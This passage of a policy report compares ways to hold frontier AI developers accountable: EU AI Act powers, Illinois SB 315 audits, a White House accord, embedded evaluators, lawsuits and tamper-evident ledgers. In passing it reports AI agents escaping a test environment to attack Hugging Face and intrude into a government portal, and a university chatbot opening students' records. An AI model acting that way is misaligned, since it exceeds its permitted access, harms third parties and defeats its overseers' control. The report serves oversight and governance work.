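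Split keys can work for years when the holders really are separate. Since 2010, a minimum number of trusted people have had to attend each ceremony that uses the main key securing the internet's address system. The worst known problem was a safe that wouldn't open in 2020, which delayed a ceremony by a few days.

AI weights are harder to control than that key because the laboratory produces them. They exist unencrypted on its training computers before anyone splits a key, so it could keep a copy. Three holders could also combine their shares in secret. If the laboratory's hardware could load the weights only after three approvals were recorded on a public ledger, outsiders would at least see that approval had been given, but the laboratory owns or rents that hardware. A rule about release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was running the agents in an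 internal test.

### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act provides the kind of legal powers these schemes lack. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and national authorities can ask to see them. The logging article doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most such systems, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

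The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are more relevant to frontier developers, and have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion. At a 50% chance of detection, that fine alone would not deter the early release, but withdrawing the model would also remove much of the gain.

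The Commission doesn't depend on developers for its income, though it is a political body and may hesitate to punish American companies during a trade dispute. The best-known test of the system so far was a report rather than a fine. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office. The duty to report may be less certain than that disclosure suggests, because the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company whose unreleased model copies another firm's private code could argue that it caused no such result.

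### Audits by law in Illinois and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York already had laws on transparency and reporting, but neither required an independent auditor. The Illinois General Assembly passed the Act with support from both parties, and the final House vote was 110 to 0.

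Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each year, the developer must hire an auditor who has suitable expertise and none of the conflicts of interest listed in the law. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and examines the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must give it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general and publish a redacted version.

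The law also covers models that a developer uses only internally. The developer must send the state a summary of the risks from such use, normally every three months. The text the Illinois General Assembly passed specifically mentions the risk that a model will evade oversight. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

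The penalties are much weaker than the reporting duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says only the attorney general can enforce the law. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the law gives victims no right to sue under it and exempts some information from public-records requests.

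A bad audit report could cost a company more than the fine. Cooley, which advises developers, warns them that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It also suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. If a developer sent its most awkward findings through its lawyers, the auditor might have less evidence to examine.

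Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, so it has no track record. Its auditors will judge developers partly against safety frameworks that the developers write and may revise. An auditor could catch a company breaking its own promise to pause, but might not object if the company had properly removed the promise first.

California has focused on the auditors. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI developers, and to give participating developers some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed anyone to report their misconduct to it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the auditor laws that California enacted in autumn 2026 as creating a process for validating AI auditors. Such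 a process gives the state some power over careless auditors, but it does not by itself give anyone the right to inspect a developer that declines an audit.

### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces its main commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive all their reports.

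Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. In Bovens's terms, the board committee is a forum, and may be a powerful one because directors can replace a chief executive. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, who may profit from a risk that falls on other people.

The accord also leaves the choice of auditor largely open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define independence or address conflicts of interest, so one company could hire a rigorous auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap exists regardless.

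The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it possible to check whether the companies have appointed anyone, but not whether the auditors found anything.

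A voluntary promise can have some legal force in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer advertised an independent audit that never took place, the FTC could bring a case. The FTC's chairman is one of four officials leading the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which according to Crowell & Moring has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Congress could also write similar commitments into law. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill described in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, would require critical incidents to be reported within 72 hours, including those involving internal models.

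### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei promised in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see a warning in time to stop a test. By contrast, METR's investigators saw the Hugging Face records only after the attack, under terms that OpenAI had set.

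The pledges are too recent to have a track record, but American banking offers a comparison. Regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, with a legal right to see the banks' records. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of them in 2012, when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had left data on the trades out of its regular reports to a regulator. The examiners lacked a complete record even though they worked on site, but regulators had the power to fine the bank afterwards and did so. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI will have no power to impose fines, so their influence will depend on whether they can publish a finding or take it to a regulator without the company's consent.

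Meta created its Oversight Board to review its rulings on what people may post, which shows that a company can give outsiders binding power over some of its decisions. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by one of the board's founding members, says that the board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta. In one case, the board made Meta restore a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned about scams. The board's wider recommendations are not binding, and Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds it. An AI company could let evaluators veto a release, but a veto over a product worth billions would cost the company far more than restoring a video.

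### Lawsuits

Courts can help people who had no part in any of these arrangements. A judge doesn't depend on the developer for money, can order it to hand over documents, and can award damages without a fixed maximum. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports that experts consider liability clear in some cases, but that courts have not fully tested how existing laws apply to AI. Intent and knowledge are especially hard to prove. Hacking laws usually punish people who break into computers on purpose, and OpenAI's managers did not order the attack on Hugging Face. According to Görgen, a legal advocacy group has nevertheless sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law.

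A negligence claim requires less. The victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Dated records would be very important evidence. For example, an alert like the one of 27 June could help show that a company knew of a danger before the harm occurred.

If a company deliberately destroys electronic evidence that it should have kept for a case, an American federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. A tamper-evident log would make the destruction easier to prove. However, the rule gives companies a reason to record less, unless the law specifies what they must record.

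### Registration, deadlines and audits of tests

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) proposes three legal requirements. Developers would have to register frontier models before deploying them, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and undergo independent audits that cover testing environments as well as finished products. None of these requirements would make a developer slow down, and August, an AI auditor, thinks a pause is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first.

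August's argument draws on an audit she carried out for a university. Its chatbot was supposed to answer general questions about things like the academic calendar, but it had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the problem when they saw the access logs. No official record of the incident existed, and no rule required one. August calls this a near miss and says most organisations she works with do not record such events.

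The proposal would fill some gaps in current law. Registration would give a regulator a list of models, which it could use to see whether any had missed an audit. Extending audits to testing environments would cover the kind of test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. OpenAI's delay in telling the government about the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would have broken a 72-hour reporting deadline, provided the law counted the intrusion as an incident. California's 2025 law, for example, counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

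Definitions based on harm will exclude most near misses. A broader reporting duty would produce many more reports. August mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. An agency that received reports of all of them would need enough staff to find the few that mattered.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

August's third requirement and the Illinois law both rely on auditors, who usually work for the companies they judge. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares these auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could switch to a more generous agency. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their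 survival.

Scholl criticises a proposal much like the original SB 813, under which developers would choose among licensed verifiers. He also mentions that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Suppose an AI auditor earns $5 million a year from one developer, and approving a bad safety test carries a 10% chance of a $745,000 fine. The expected fine is $74,500, while the auditor might lose the client by reporting honestly. Auditors also have a reason to protect their reputations, since losing its reputation destroyed Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. That incentive is weaker when a market has only a few large auditors that governments are reluctant to lose.

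The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to recheck some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

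Illinois could copy this by choosing each developer's auditor and collecting the fee itself. AI audits would still be harder than measuring a chimney, where two engineers should get similar readings, because two evaluators may reasonably disagree about what a model can do. Krywko also notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An annual audit might describe a model the company has already replaced.

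### The arrangements compared

The table leaves out California's new laws, which mainly affect the quality of the auditors in other rows.

| Arrangement | Are the entries true? | Is the record complete? | Who has access | Who judges | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed log | Not checked | Not checked | Anyone, though often only to hashes | Nobody in particular | None |
| Slashing | Checked only where signatures prove a breach | Not checked | Anyone | A program | Loss of the deposit |
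| Three-of-five key | Each holder has to find out | Hidden copies stay hidden | The key holders, if the laboratory agrees | The key holders | No release |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Authorities can check | Systems must log events automatically | Authorities, on request | National authorities | Fines, withdrawal |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The Commission can test the model | The Commission can demand documents | The Commission and its experts | The Commission, subject to the courts | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, withdrawal |
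| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An auditor checks | An auditor checks, and the law protects whistleblowers | The state in full, the public in part | The auditor, then the attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | An auditor checks | Depends on the auditor's contract | The company's board | The board committee | None from outside |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators can watch the work | Depends on what the company opens to them | The evaluators | The evaluators | Publicity, if they may publish |
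| Lawsuits | Experts and opposing lawyers test them | Each side must hand over relevant documents | The parties, and often the public | A judge or jury | Damages and court orders |

The institutions with legal powers are stronger in nearly every column, but most of them start late or have hardly used those powers. Sanctions that are rarely used may not deter anyone. A 2007 American law lets the Food and Drug Administration fine researchers more than $10,000 a day for failing to publish the results of certain clinical trials, but the agency did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until 2021.

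### Where a ledger would help

A ledger could make several of these institutions work better at little cost. Illinois's auditors will visit once a year and examine logs that the developer has held all along. If the developer had to send the Merkle root of its safety log to the state's emergency management agency every day, the agency would act as a witness, and the auditor could check that nobody had rewritten the log since. The same roots would help settle when the 72-hour deadline began.

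Recording test plans in advance is another good use, provided somebody rejects results that lack a recorded plan. A regulator could refuse to consider a safety test unless the developer had committed beforehand to the tasks, the number of attempts and the passing score, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. For both uses, a trusted regulator could keep the hashes without a blockchain.

Rival developers may not agree on such a record keeper, especially if they operate in different countries. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to slow development. These suits may make the companies wary of running a shared record among themselves. A permissioned ledger with regulators and universities among its members could hold cryptographic commitments to incident reports without letting competitors read the reports.

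The case is strongest between hostile states. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust one another can make agreements about AI. Cryptographers dealt with a version of this problem during the Cold War, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories studied how the United States could place earthquake sensors on Soviet soil to detect secret nuclear tests. The Americans had to know that nobody had altered the readings, and the Soviets wanted to read every message to make sure the sensors were not spying. Digital signatures allowed both, because the Soviets could read and check a signed message but not forge one.

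An agreement to inspect AI data centres could use the same approach for readings from power meters and chips. For two governments, a hash chain that both sign and copy would be enough. If there were ten, they could use a permissioned ledger and would not have to agree on who keeps the master copy. If the record showed an undeclared training run, no court could compel the offender to stop. The other governments would have to respond themselves, by demanding an inspection, restricting chip exports or leaving the agreement.
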